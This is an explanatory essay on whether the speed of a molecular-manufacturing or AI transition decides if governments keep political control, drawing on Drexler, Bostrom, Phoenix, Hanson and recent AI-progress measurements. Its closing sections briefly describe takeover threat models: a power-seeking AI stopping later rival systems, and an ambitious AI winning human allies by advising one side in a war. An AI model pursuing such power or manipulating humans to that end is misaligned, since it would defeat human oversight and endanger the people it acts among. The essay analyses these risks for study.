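# The speed of a technological transition and whether governments can keep political control

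## The question and the technologies behind it

A few proposed technologies could quickly multiply what their owner can make and do. Writers on the subject have mostly considered molecular manufacturing and advanced artificial intelligence. Molecular manufacturing would use machines far too small to see to build products by guiding molecules into exact positions. Either technology could give one state, company or group (the "first mover") far more economic and military power than any other. The open question is whether governments' ability to keep political control depends mainly on the speed of that change or on other factors.

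Suppose a laboratory has a desk-sized machine that can make almost anything from cheap raw materials, including medicines, missiles and more machines like itself. The country's legislature needs two years to draft and pass a law about such machines. If the laboratory needs twenty years to get from one machine to an industry that rivals everyone else's, legislators have time to pass the law and correct their first mistakes. If it needs a month, whoever runs the laboratory may be able to ignore the law by the time it passes. If it needs three years, the result probably depends on things other than speed, such as how early anyone in government noticed and whether the laboratory answers to shareholders or to the military.

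Transition speed means how quickly a technology goes from its first working version to one that can outmatch existing economic or military power. Research before the first working version does not count, so a technology could take half a century to arrive and still upend the balance of power within a month.

### Molecular manufacturing and the assembler

Ordinary industry handles atoms in bulk, by cutting, melting, pouring and etching. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed handling them with molecular precision. His central device was the assembler, a nanoscale machine that builds other structures under programmed control. It would hold a large molecule as its workpiece, bring a small reactive molecule against it at a chosen spot so that the two bond, and repeat this at the next spot. An assembler is itself an arrangement of atoms, so assemblers with the right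 instructions could build more assemblers.

Living cells already do something like this. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the specified order. A ribosome can only make these chains, whereas Drexler expected assemblers to make solid objects of metal, ceramic or diamond. He wrote that assemblers could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, but he conceded in the same book that some possible objects would be beyond them, as Freitas and Merkle point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004).

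Drexler later put more weight on a tamer-looking design. He described it to the charity evaluator GiveWell for GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a review that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy also publishes. This is the nanofactory, a box of desktop size or larger. Common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon go in as simple molecules, rows of tiny fixed devices guide those molecules together, and out comes whatever object a data file describes, much as with a 3D printer. Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* projects that such equipment could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, which is a little less than three hours. A nanofactory could also make further nanofactories. So the self-copying that worries political writers does not require swarms of microscopic robots. (The literature also uses the names molecular nanotechnology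 and atomically precise manufacturing, sometimes with fine distinctions between them.)

As far as is publicly known, nobody had built an assembler or a nanofactory by 2026. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) wrote that the technology did not exist and might not be feasible, though they thought some laboratory work pointed towards it. Scanning tunnelling microscopes can move single atoms to chosen places. Three researchers won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on molecules whose movements chemists can control. In DNA origami, strands of DNA fold themselves in solution into a shape the designer chose. None of these is a machine that can build a copy of itself from simple chemicals.

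Scientists disagree about whether anyone will ever build a nanofactory. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, objected in 2001 that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to fit around the few reacting atoms and too sticky to let go of them afterwards, and he and Drexler later debated publicly in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler's answer, as GiveWell reports it, is that such critics misunderstood him and that literally building "atom by atom" is an inaccurate popularization, though his own 1986 book had talked of bonding atoms a few at a time. The physicist Richard Jones accepts that soft machines made of biological molecules are a promising start but is sceptical that anyone can get from them to the hard, stiff machinery of the nanofactory. He blames slow progress mainly on the difficulty of the science, while Drexler blames the lack of agreement about feasibility and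 about which route to take. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but declined to rely on them, because nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, the error rates, the speed or the efficiency of such systems. The Royal Society in London was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence that the machines were possible. GiveWell concluded that no accepted proof or refutation exists. The American committee's finding poses the greatest difficulty for the political question, because judging whether a transition would take days or decades requires knowing the speed and error rates.

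AI systems, by contrast, already exist, and companies sell access to them. Superintelligence, meaning a machine that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, is still a projection. So is the intelligence explosion that might produce it, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. In 1986, Drexler already expected AI to help design assemblers and the things they would build, and he warned separately of AI systems that could make better AI systems. Even his version of the political argument therefore did not depend on nanotechnology alone.

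### What "control" could mean

Political control is the ability of legitimate public institutions to set and enforce limits on whoever holds the technology, including the government itself. It involves three questions that people easily confuse. The first is whether a state can inspect, license or shut down developers' laboratories on its own territory. The second is whether other states can stop any one state from dominating. The third is whether a country's voters, courts and legislatures can still restrain or remove the people in charge of its government.

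A government can control a technology while its citizens lose all control over the government, as one of Drexler's scenarios shows. He presumed that some government would effectively control the organisation leading in assemblers, because the technology would matter too much militarily to be left alone. Regulation would have succeeded in the sense that the developers obeyed the state. But people have some power over governments because governments have always needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. A state with assemblers would not need factory or farm workers, and advanced AI could replace its engineers and administrators too. The state could listen to everyone without employing half the population to do it, and could even, in Drexler's phrase, "simply discard people".

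Drexler did not think this outcome was automatic. A democratic government that stopped needing its people as taxpayers and bureaucrats might stop burdening them, and he thought some of the resulting possibilities could be desirable. He feared a government that exists to exploit its population. In both cases, people would have much less of the leverage that comes from being needed and would depend on the quality of their institutions.

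### Slow, moderate and fast

The vocabulary for transition speed comes mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses "takeoff" for the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, and classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. People have time to respond during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they have no time to deliberate and must rely on preparations already in place. Bostrom warns that people might not notice anything unusual "before the game is already lost". A legislature that takes two years to pass a law could respond to a slow takeoff but not to a fast one. A moderate takeoff is the hard case, because it may last about as long as a government needs to respond.

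Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on his book *Superintelligence*, called his argument for this view one of the most controversial in the book. In *Superintelligence 6*, her summary of the chapter, she wrote that she did not think the argument held.

The meanings of the labels have also shifted. A textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA gives, as an example of slow takeoff, an economy that grows by 10 to 30 percent a year before accelerating further. At 10 percent an economy doubles in a little over seven years, and at 30 percent in under three. Single countries have grown that fast for a time, but the world economy never has. Such growth may be slow compared with an overnight explosion, but it is closer to moderate on Bostrom's timescale. Two writers who disagree about whether a "slow" transition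 is safe may therefore have different numbers of years in mind.

The speed of a transition matters politically because the first mover might end it with a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other assets large enough to allow complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this depends on the actor's situation, so a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It is also hard to tell when anyone has had such an advantage. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one commenter suggested that the United States may have had one when it alone had the atomic bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing a large part of its territory, army and factories to Germany, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.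 Grace wrote that even if the United States could have dominated the world that way, a small group inside the country would have found it hard to do so.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top level that can fend off any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control such things as taxation and the allocation of territory. He thought one could plausibly follow if a single agency got a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology, since it could use its superiority to keep others from catching up. But an actor can have a decisive strategic advantage without creating a singleton, because it might decline to use that advantage. A singleton might also come about by agreement, without conquest.

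A singleton does not have to be a tyranny either. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine and a democratic world republic. The republic is the reverse of Drexler's obedient laboratory, since no rival states remain to balance the government but citizens may still control it. When an ordinary state goes bad, people can emigrate, other states can intervene, and better-run societies nearby offer a model for reform. None of these remedies is available under a bad singleton.

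### Who has asked, and what they answered

Drexler put the question in its modern form in 1986, when he warned that a state with the first assemblers could quickly build a decisive military force and that it would be too dangerous to let an oppressive state lead. The physicist Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, took up the question in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a conference of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology. He doubted that any nation would gain such a lead, partly because nuclear weapons would still deter attack and partly because several countries would develop the necessary industry at once. But he worried that new kinds of weapon might come faster than diplomats could negotiate, intelligence services could assess them, or politicians could agree on a response, and that the result could be an arms race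 and a war with no country clearly ahead.

In the 2000s the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small research and advocacy group, continued to work on the subject. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, its co-founders Treder and Phoenix called the time needed to reach "exponential distribution of molecular manufacturing" a major unknown in judging the risks. They thought some form of international regulation might be necessary, but listed both a fast arms race and "worldwide oppressive governance" among the dangers. A government strong enough to prevent the arms race might itself be oppressive.

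The argument moved largely to AI with Bostrom's 2014 book, and AI researchers have continued it since. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues, as Drexler did about a different technology, that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage.

One answer is that the speed of the transition determines whether governments can keep political control. The AI researcher Paul Christiano came close to this view in the discussion under Grace's post. He agreed that very fast change could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, and added that without rapid change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

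Another answer is to prepare in advance. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends this because it accepts that change may outrun human institutions, leaving no time for long deliberation or trial and error. A related view is that the technology will spread. In a scenario from the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, Japanese researchers build the first assembler and keep their methods quiet, but a French laboratory soon succeeds with a somewhat different design. In that case, the first mover would have rivals again before it could escape constraint. However, the scenario only illustrates this possibility, because the timing of the French success is invented.

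The remaining answer is that governments can lose political control even when change is slow. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a gradual AI takeoff could leave one actor with a decisive strategic advantage. Citizens could also lose control of their state over several decades if it needed their work a little less each year, even if elections continued on schedule.

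## How fast a breakthrough could grow

Drexler expected the first assemblers to bring a sudden jump in what their owner could make, because three delays of ordinary industry would shrink or disappear. Factories take years to build, but assemblers would copy themselves. Engineers usually build and test one machine before they design the next, but Drexler thought they could design assembler-made products on computers years ahead and have the files ready when the first assembler worked. New products also need new parts, which suppliers must first learn to make, but an assembler's parts would be ordinary atoms, which are cheap, ready-made, and interchangeable with others of the same element.

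### Drexler's replicator

A population that doubles at regular intervals follows the formula

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

where N0 is the number at the start, t is the time since then, and T is the doubling time.

Drexler's worked example, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, begins with an assembler of about a million atoms. Extra arms, a tape of instructions and a simple computer bring the whole machine to less than 150 million atoms, which he rounded up to a billion to leave a wide margin. He assumed that the machine could place a million atoms per second, about as fast as a quick enzyme processes molecules. It would then copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If every copy also made copies, the number of machines would double 36 times in ten hours, reaching 2^36, or about 69 billion, compared with the 36 copies that the original could make alone.

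At a billion carbon atoms each, or about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, all 69 billion machines together would weigh only a little over a milligram, much less than a grain of rice. Reaching a ton takes about 66 doublings, or 18 hours, which agrees with Drexler's remark that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day. He added that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if the bottle of chemicals had not run dry long before, so he knew that the formula only holds while nothing runs short.

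Drexler's guess of a 1,000-second doubling time is close to what you would expect from biology for something so small. Freitas and Merkle plotted copying time against mass for 126 living species and nine real or proposed artificial replicators, and fitted the line T = 1.78 × 10^7 × M^(1/4), with T in seconds and M in kilograms. For the mass of Drexler's replicator, the formula gives about 1,200 seconds. But living cells had billions of years to evolve fast copying. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also plots an assembler that Freitas and Merkle designed themselves, which would copy itself at least a thousand times more slowly than the biological trend, though still at least ten times faster than conventional industrial machinery.

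Larger machines copy themselves far more slowly. In the early 1980s NASA studied a self-copying lunar factory that would have weighed 100 tons and taken a year to copy itself. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a modern machine shop or industrial park might need between a month and a year to make its own equivalent. A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, which means 20 years if each takes a year and less than six hours if each takes 1,000 seconds. The book gives two and a half days for the second case, which seems to be an arithmetic error. Drexler's argument therefore depends almost entirely on T, and on whether T stays small as the system grows from a milligram to a ton and then to an industry.

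### From a first fabricator to a desktop factory

A single assembler placing a million atoms per second would take more than a billion years to make a gram of product. Critics in the early 2000s could therefore say that engineers would need decades to get from the first nanoscale machine to useful products. Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, tried to answer them in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003). He assumed that someone had already built a "fabricator", a simplified assembler without its own computer, and asked how long it would take to get from there to useful products.

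Phoenix's fabricator is a cube 200 nanometres wide, and it builds a block about as big as itself. Simple machinery joins eight blocks into one block twice as wide, then joins eight of those, and so on until the product is a cube 10.5 centimetres across. The complete factory would be about a metre wide and weigh less than ten kilograms. It could make up to four kilograms of product in about three hours. He called the three-hour figure "plausible, though not defensible", because it depends on a fabricator that nobody has designed in detail. Other estimates he considered ranged from 15 minutes to 28 hours.

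To get from one fabricator to this factory, each device builds another with twice its capacity. One might expect a doubling every three hours, but the factory also contains walls, computers, spare fabricators and machinery for moving blocks, and it has to make all of these too. Background radiation adds another delay, because it will damage some of the tiny parts during construction and the factory needs time to replace them. Phoenix allowed two production cycles per doubling while the devices are very small and at least five once they are larger:

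- 12 doublings of two cycles each produce 4,096 fabricators, which takes 24 cycles.
- Those fabricators build the first complete production module, a box a few thousandths of a centimetre across or less, in three cycles.
- 44 more doublings of at least five cycles each multiply that module into a full-sized factory, which takes at least 220 cycles.

The total is roughly 250 to 300 cycles, and at three hours per cycle, Phoenix estimated a minimum of about 40 days. For most of the growth, the doubling time is therefore about 15 hours, over fifty times Drexler's 1,000 seconds. Forty days is still very fast by any legislature's standards.

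It is also a minimum, reached only if every design works the first time. The sequence involves about 60 different devices, each roughly twice as large as the one before, and Phoenix wrote that nobody could estimate the debugging time with any certainty. If engineers needed only one week to find and fix the faults in each device, debugging alone would take more than a year. That would move the transition from the fast end of "moderate" on Bostrom's scale to a pace that might at least give legislators time to debate it.

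The Center made bolder predictions in public. Phoenix told Rawstern (2003), in *All About Bootstrapping*, that a programme like the Manhattan Project would need four or five years for the fabricator and "another three months or so" for the factory. He concluded that governments would have to work out policy beforehand, because they would have no time to make it in reaction to events. His colleague Mike Treder said in the Foresight Institute's *Nanofactory design study prompts concern* that each desktop factory could make ten thousand more "pretty quickly".

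Phoenix also told Rawstern that he expected someone to have done all this before 2015, but no fabricator existed even by 2026. This is some evidence that he underestimated how hard it is to get machinery to work at this scale. His three-month estimate may also be too short, since debugging 60 new devices is the same kind of work. The missed date doesn't test that estimate directly, because the three months start only when the fabricator works.

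### Energy, materials and testing

Other physical limits matter once the owner of the first factory wants thousands more. Phoenix estimated that his design would use about 140 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of product. Making four kilograms in three hours would release about 200 kilowatts of heat, as much as a hundred electric kettles, from a box of about half a cubic metre. He thought less than two litres of icy coolant per second could carry the heat away. An engineer could manage one box without great difficulty, though Phoenix suggested running it more slowly at home. Treder's ten thousand boxes, running at full speed, would draw two gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. Making a million tons of products would take 140 terawatt-hours, close to Sweden's annual electricity use.

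The owner could have the factories make solar panels, but growth would then be limited by how fast the panels collect energy. A one-kilogram panel that delivers 50 watts on average over day and night would need about four months to return the energy used to make it. A panel a hundred times lighter with the same output would need little more than a day. So energy need not stop the growth, but it can lengthen the doubling time from hours to days or months, depending on untested designs. Phoenix expected later factories to use far less power, since his first version wastes a great deal by controlling every step separately.

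Materials are harder to assess. Carbon and hydrogen are plentiful, but the fabricator needs them in the form of particular molecules, and ultrapure complex chemicals can cost thousands of dollars per gram. Phoenix expected the actual feedstock to be simple and cheap, but admitted that nobody could settle its cost without a fabricator design. Freitas and Merkle note that a replicator's copying time depends partly on how much of the work somebody else has already done. One of the quickest machines on their chart is a LEGO robot, which can copy itself fast because it assembles a small number of finished parts. A machine that starts from specially prepared chemicals has less work to do than one that starts from raw chemicals, but it can grow only as fast as ordinary chemical plants can supply them.

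In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Gubrud imagined replicators that double in perhaps fifteen minutes, build a second set of production machines, and finish a national arsenal in about a day. That timetable assumes that any special facilities already exist. He thought early systems would probably be slower, and would need more energy, more specialised feedstocks and a controlled environment such as a vat of fluid. Only advanced systems would take their materials directly from the surroundings and build their own facilities. The blogger selenite0 made a similar objection to Phoenix, arguing that the basic design could probably work but would need a lot of supporting infrastructure and could not copy itself as fast as Phoenix claimed.

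Testing could slow a breakthrough even if engineers prepared designs in advance, as Drexler hoped. Designing ahead works when engineers can calculate how a thing will behave. Phoenix tried to make this possible for his factory by using plain blocks of diamond, avoiding parts smaller than about a nanometre and leaving out most sensors, so that everything above the level of the fabricator would be ordinary mechanics. He argued that simulation is reliable for such machinery and that a team could finish the factory's plans before the fabricator existed. But the fabricator is a chemical machine, and the American committee that reviewed Drexler's work found that nobody could predict the speed or error rate of such machines. If real fabricators make more mistakes than the planners assumed, the finished designs will need changing. Weapons and medicines would also need real-world tests, such as flying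 a missile or observing a drug's effects in people for weeks.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a more basic objection in *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013). He accepted that physics allows full nanotechnology, but the only argument he could find for its sudden arrival was that people who already had it could do many things quickly. Modern jets can circle the world in a day or two, but that does not mean the first country with any industry could have conquered the world. Hanson saw a wide range of intermediate abilities between present technology and the nanofactory. He guessed that engineers had covered 10 to 30 percent of the distance since 1986, with no visible acceleration, and had one to three centuries to go.

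The length of that wait does not itself make the transition slow, since the transition is timed from the first working version. Hanson's intermediate steps would make it slow. If many firms sell clumsy, half-capable fabricators for fifty years before anyone makes a good one, the good one improves an existing industry, and nobody goes from having no fabricator to having a fully capable one. If the half-capable versions are useless, Phoenix's estimates of 40 days or one year become relevant again. A commenter under Hanson's post also pointed out that the estimate of centuries is weak because it assumes that humans do the research.

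### The software feedback loop

An AI system is much easier to copy than an assembler. Copying a program takes minutes, and the copy works as well as the original. But each copy needs a computer chip to run on, and chip factories take years to build, so the supply of chips soon limits the number of copies. The argument for rapid growth in AI is therefore that an intelligence explosion could happen in software alone, with AI systems improving their own software on the same chips and then using those gains to improve it further. Whether this feedback loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

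A simple model from the economics of innovation makes this precise. Let A be the level of software, meaning how much useful AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and let E be the research effort. Then

dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way, so that twice as many of them achieve less than twice as much. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder the next percentage gain becomes as the software improves. While humans do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, E rises in proportion to A, because better software on the same chips amounts to more researchers. Substituting this gives a growth rate proportional to

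A^(λ−β)

Writers usually express the condition for acceleration as a ratio, r = λ/β. When r > 1, every improvement makes the next one come sooner, so the loop accelerates. When r = 1, the loop continues at a steady exponential rate. When r < 1, every improvement makes the next one take longer, so the loop slows down.

Small differences in r have large effects. Suppose for simplicity that λ = 1, so that each doubling of the software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, and that the first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) then take about 19 months if r = 1.2, but more than 13 years if r = 0.7. Whenever r is above 1, the formula has software improving without limit in a finite time, because the model leaves out whatever would eventually stop the growth.

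Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, reviewed evidence on how fast research effort has improved AI algorithms and concluded that r could well be high enough for a runaway loop, even with no additional chips. They took seriously the objections that training a new AI system from scratch takes months and that testing new ideas often requires expensive computing, but found possible ways around both. For example, an algorithm that needs half as much computing can halve the length of a training run, and researchers can try many ideas on small models first, though it is less clear how well ideas that succeed on small models work on large ones.

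Davidson and Houlden (2025) then estimated the size of the effect in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. In the model Forethought published with their paper, computing power stays fixed and research labour grows in proportion to the software. The result depends on how much AI speeds up research at first, on r, and on how far software can improve before it reaches a physical limit on efficiency. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. The change would not happen overnight, but a government planning on a three-year timetable would lose most of that time.

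The main dispute is about computing. AI research needs experiments as well as thought, and even a million brilliant programs would have to share the same chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the EA Forum, uses data on AI laboratories to work out the consequence. It puts the continuous growth rate of software at about 1.1 a year (roughly tripling every year), that of research computing at 1.3 and that of research labour at 0.85. If two thirds of the effect comes from computing and one third from labour, the combined input grows at about 1.15 a year, almost the same rate as software, so r is close to 1. But in a software-only loop, computing stays fixed and only labour grows. This divides r by about three, leaving it well below 1, and the loop fades.

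Neither side has strong evidence on the most important question, which is what would happen if only research labour grew. Laboratories have increased their staff, chips and data together, so their past progress can't answer it. The post proposes giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much of the apparent progress in software comes from better data. Until someone runs such experiments, any confident estimate of r will rest mostly on a guess about how far research labour can replace computing.

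Better software could also increase physical production. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a sequence in which AI first directs human workers, then runs robots that build more robots and factories, and may finally develop nanotechnology. The first formula in this section applies again, with robots and factories as N. Since Freitas and Merkle found that large machines take months or years to copy themselves, the robot stage would begin at the speed of heavy industry, even if the software loop before it took only months.

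### What the measurements show in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long tasks take skilled people and then finds the length of task at which an AI model succeeds half the time. It calls this the model's time horizon. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is three and a half minutes. By spring 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. The January figures imply a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with more than six months over the whole period since 2019. (METR later corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered the recent values by up to 20 percent.)

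METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the best instrument for tracking the trend is becoming unreliable just as the trend becomes most interesting. A doubling every three months also does not mean that r is above 1, because the laboratories were buying more chips and hiring more people throughout this period, whereas r describes what AI research can achieve without more chips. The time horizon also measures difficulty on well-defined tasks, and doubling it does not double a model's economic or military value.

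Figures from inside the laboratories come closer to measuring the feedback loop. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) that its AI system, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervise the work.

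The rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months is startling, but research may not be going much faster as a result. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and the other 74 percent took as long as before, the work would take 74 percent of the old time, so the pace would rise by about a third. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that it does not lead, or smaller, because its own share still takes time. AI would have to remove half of the total time to double the pace, and nine tenths to raise it tenfold, including the time spent on human decisions and waiting for experiments. The loop may have started, but these numbers are compatible with both a high and a low r.

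### The case for slow arrival

Hanson had already made his argument about sudden growth in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, before he made it to Drexler. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might improve itself until it surpassed the rest of the world. He pointed to human evolution, where fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that took over the planet, and argued that a mind able to redesign itself could go further and faster.

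Hanson disagreed, arguing that most progress comes from many small improvements made in many places, which people copy, sell and share. He thought intelligence was a large collection of useful methods and knowledge, with no single key insight, so he doubted that one laboratory could find enough of them alone to overtake everyone else combined. Farming and industry both made growth much faster, and their pioneers gained a good deal, but neither let one small group outgrow the rest of the world.

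Hanson thinks the next great change could make the world economy double in weeks or months, where it now takes about 15 years or more, but he rejects the idea that one project would capture all of that growth. A world economy that doubled every month would overwhelm a parliament, but if the growth were widely shared, there would be many powerful actors who could restrain one another.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the transition will be slow in a more ordinary sense. It distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, making useful products, and adopting those products. Methods can improve in months, but adoption is only as fast as people and organisations change their habits, rules and buildings. The essay's main precedent is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little by just replacing the steam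 engine with an electric one. The large gains came when they rebuilt the factory so that each machine had its own motor and retrained the workers, which took about forty years.

Where mistakes can do serious harm, they expect adoption to be slower still. They give the example of software that the American company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but independent researchers found that it missed about two thirds of cases. Hospitals that learn from such failures will test the next system for longer. A better AI model does not remove this delay, because a model that scores well on an examination may still fail on an ordinary ward, and hospitals can learn much of what they need to know only by using the system on real patients.

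This argument is strong for the economy as a whole, and fast progress on benchmarks does not refute it, since Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that methods would improve slowly. It is weaker for a first mover. The owner of a nanofactory can use it to make more nanofactories without approval from hospitals or insurers, and an AI company can set its system to work on the next one before the public adopts it. Anthropic, for example, handed Claude the lead in a quarter of its research in about six months. A first mover would still face delays from chips, power, experiments and debugging, but could skip many of the delays that come from persuading other people.

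## How a lead in time becomes a lead in power

Suppose two countries build the same kind of self-copying factory, and one of them starts a year before the other. In both countries the number of factories doubles every T, and the leader's head start is L. When the follower has been growing for a time t, the leader has been growing for t + L, so the leader has more factories by the factor

2^((t+L)/T) ÷ 2^(t/T) = 2^(L/T)

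The t cancels out. The leader therefore stays ahead by the same factor while both keep growing, and that factor depends only on how many doublings fit into the head start. If each factory turns out weapons at the same rate, it is also roughly the ratio of their armed forces. For a lead of one year:

| Doubling time (T) | Doublings in one year | Leader's forces for each unit of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
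| One month | 12 | 4,096 |
| Four months | 3 | 8 |
| One year | 1 | 2 |
| Twenty years | 0.05 | 1.04 |

An economy that grows by about 3.5 percent a year doubles in twenty years. At that pace, a one-year head start makes the leader about 3.5 percent stronger than the follower, and a difference in the skill of their generals could easily matter more. To become ten times as strong as the follower, the leader needs a head start of a little over three doublings. That is about 66 years if the economy doubles every twenty years, and about 100 days if it doubles every month.

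In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud wrote that each lost generation of replicators means roughly a two-to-one disadvantage in forces. With the fifteen-minute generations he imagined, a government that started two hours late would be eight generations behind, or outnumbered 256 to one. With the fifteen-hour doubling time of Phoenix's nanofactory, the same delay would put it at a disadvantage of only about 10 percent.

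The formula assumes that both sides double at the same rate, which Gubrud thought was unrealistic. A follower that doubles modestly faster can eventually overcome a long head start. If the leader doubles every four months and the follower every three, the follower makes up a one-year lead in three years. But the follower is weaker throughout those three years, which is a long time, and the gap is widest at the beginning.

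### When the leader runs out of resources

Exponential growth ends when energy or materials run short, and the leader's margin then begins to shrink. Suppose that both countries can grow a millionfold (20 doublings) before this happens, that the doubling time T is one month, and that the leader is a year ahead. When the leader reaches its limit after 20 months, the follower has been growing for eight months and is 4,096 times weaker. The leader has now stopped growing, so the ratio halves every month. It falls to 64 to one after six months, and the two countries are level after a year.

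The follower generally reaches its limit to growth about L, the length of the head start, after the leader does. From then on, their relative strength depends on who has more land, energy and raw materials, not on the head start. Gubrud thought countries with fast replicators might approach this point within hours of starting to build. A short doubling time therefore gives the leader a huge margin, but the leader will lose it unless it acts quickly.

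The leader is in a much better position if it can finish growing before the follower begins. Phoenix put the minimum time to get from one fabricator to a full-sized factory at about 40 days. At that speed, a first mover with a one-year lead would have its factory, and nearly eleven months to multiply it, before its rival had a working fabricator. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper about power-seeking AI systems, similarly argues that if the first such system gains power quickly compared with the time it takes the next one to appear, later systems may be too weak to defend themselves when it moves to stop them.

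### The "leading force" and nuclear weapons

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler called whoever is ahead in the race to assemblers the "leading force", and he argued that it would gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage. The formula accounts for part of this. The advantage is overwhelming because the doubling time is short compared with any likely lead, and temporary because others will build assemblers too. But Drexler also expected engineers to prepare designs in advance, so the leader's weapons would be better as well as more numerous. (What he wanted the leader to do with its advantage is a separate matter, which comes up later.)

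A leading country with 4,096 tanks for every enemy tank still cannot safely attack a country that has one missile submarine hidden at sea, because the submarine could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Gubrud considered how a country with advanced nanotechnology might get around this threat. Its machines could dig deep shelters for the whole population, perhaps within days, most of which would be spent making more digging machines. It could build small, cheap interceptors in almost any number and launch them against incoming missiles. It could also smuggle sabotage devices the size of tiny insects into the enemy's bases, where they would disable the weapons at a set time. Gubrud thought that a country that combined these measures could probably disarm even the United States without suffering retaliation.

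Gubrud then pointed out that these plans all assume a rival that does not respond. A nuclear power that saw the danger could hide its weapons better and build many more. The world had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945, and he estimated that either China or India could have tens of thousands within a decade or so, using only conventional technology. He also doubted that politicians would dare to attack a country with a large nuclear arsenal. He thought the leaders of a democracy would probably be unwilling to start an unprovoked war even against a large country that had lost its nuclear weapons.

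These are good reasons to think that a large numerical advantage is not enough, but the reply about building more warheads is weak because a decade is far longer than the build-up the warheads are meant to counter. New warheads would protect a country only if it began making them years before the breakthrough, whereas submarines already at sea would protect it from the first day. To overcome the submarines, the leader would need to invent, test and deploy ways of finding nearly all of them, and self-copying factories would speed up only the deployment. Nuclear weapons therefore don't rule out Drexler's overwhelming advantage, but they make it depend much more on research and much less on the number of machines.

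A large ratio may not be necessary either. In the discussion under Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, one reader brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who each overcame an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Others objected that the Spaniards had brought diseases to which the locals had no immunity, and had fought alongside a far larger number of local rebels. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an ambitious AI could find local allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war between humans. The conquests are weak evidence about technology because disease contributed so much to them. But they do show that we can badly underestimate an attacker's chances if we count only its own soldiers.

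### Bostrom's argument from typical leads

Bostrom argues that a project gains a decisive strategic advantage if its capability is far enough above everyone else's, and that a faster takeoff widens the gap for any given lead in time. This argument does not depend on self-copying factories. He looked at past technological races and found, according to Grace's summary, that the leaders were typically a few months to a few years ahead.

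The effect of those leads depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If it lasts days, a project with a lead of several months will probably finish before anyone else has started. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. If it lasts months or years, either could happen. Even then, the leader may have an advantage out of proportion to its lead if progress accelerates during the takeoff, as Bostrom expected. If most of the improvement comes in the last few weeks, a rival two months behind will have hardly begun to improve when the leader finishes.

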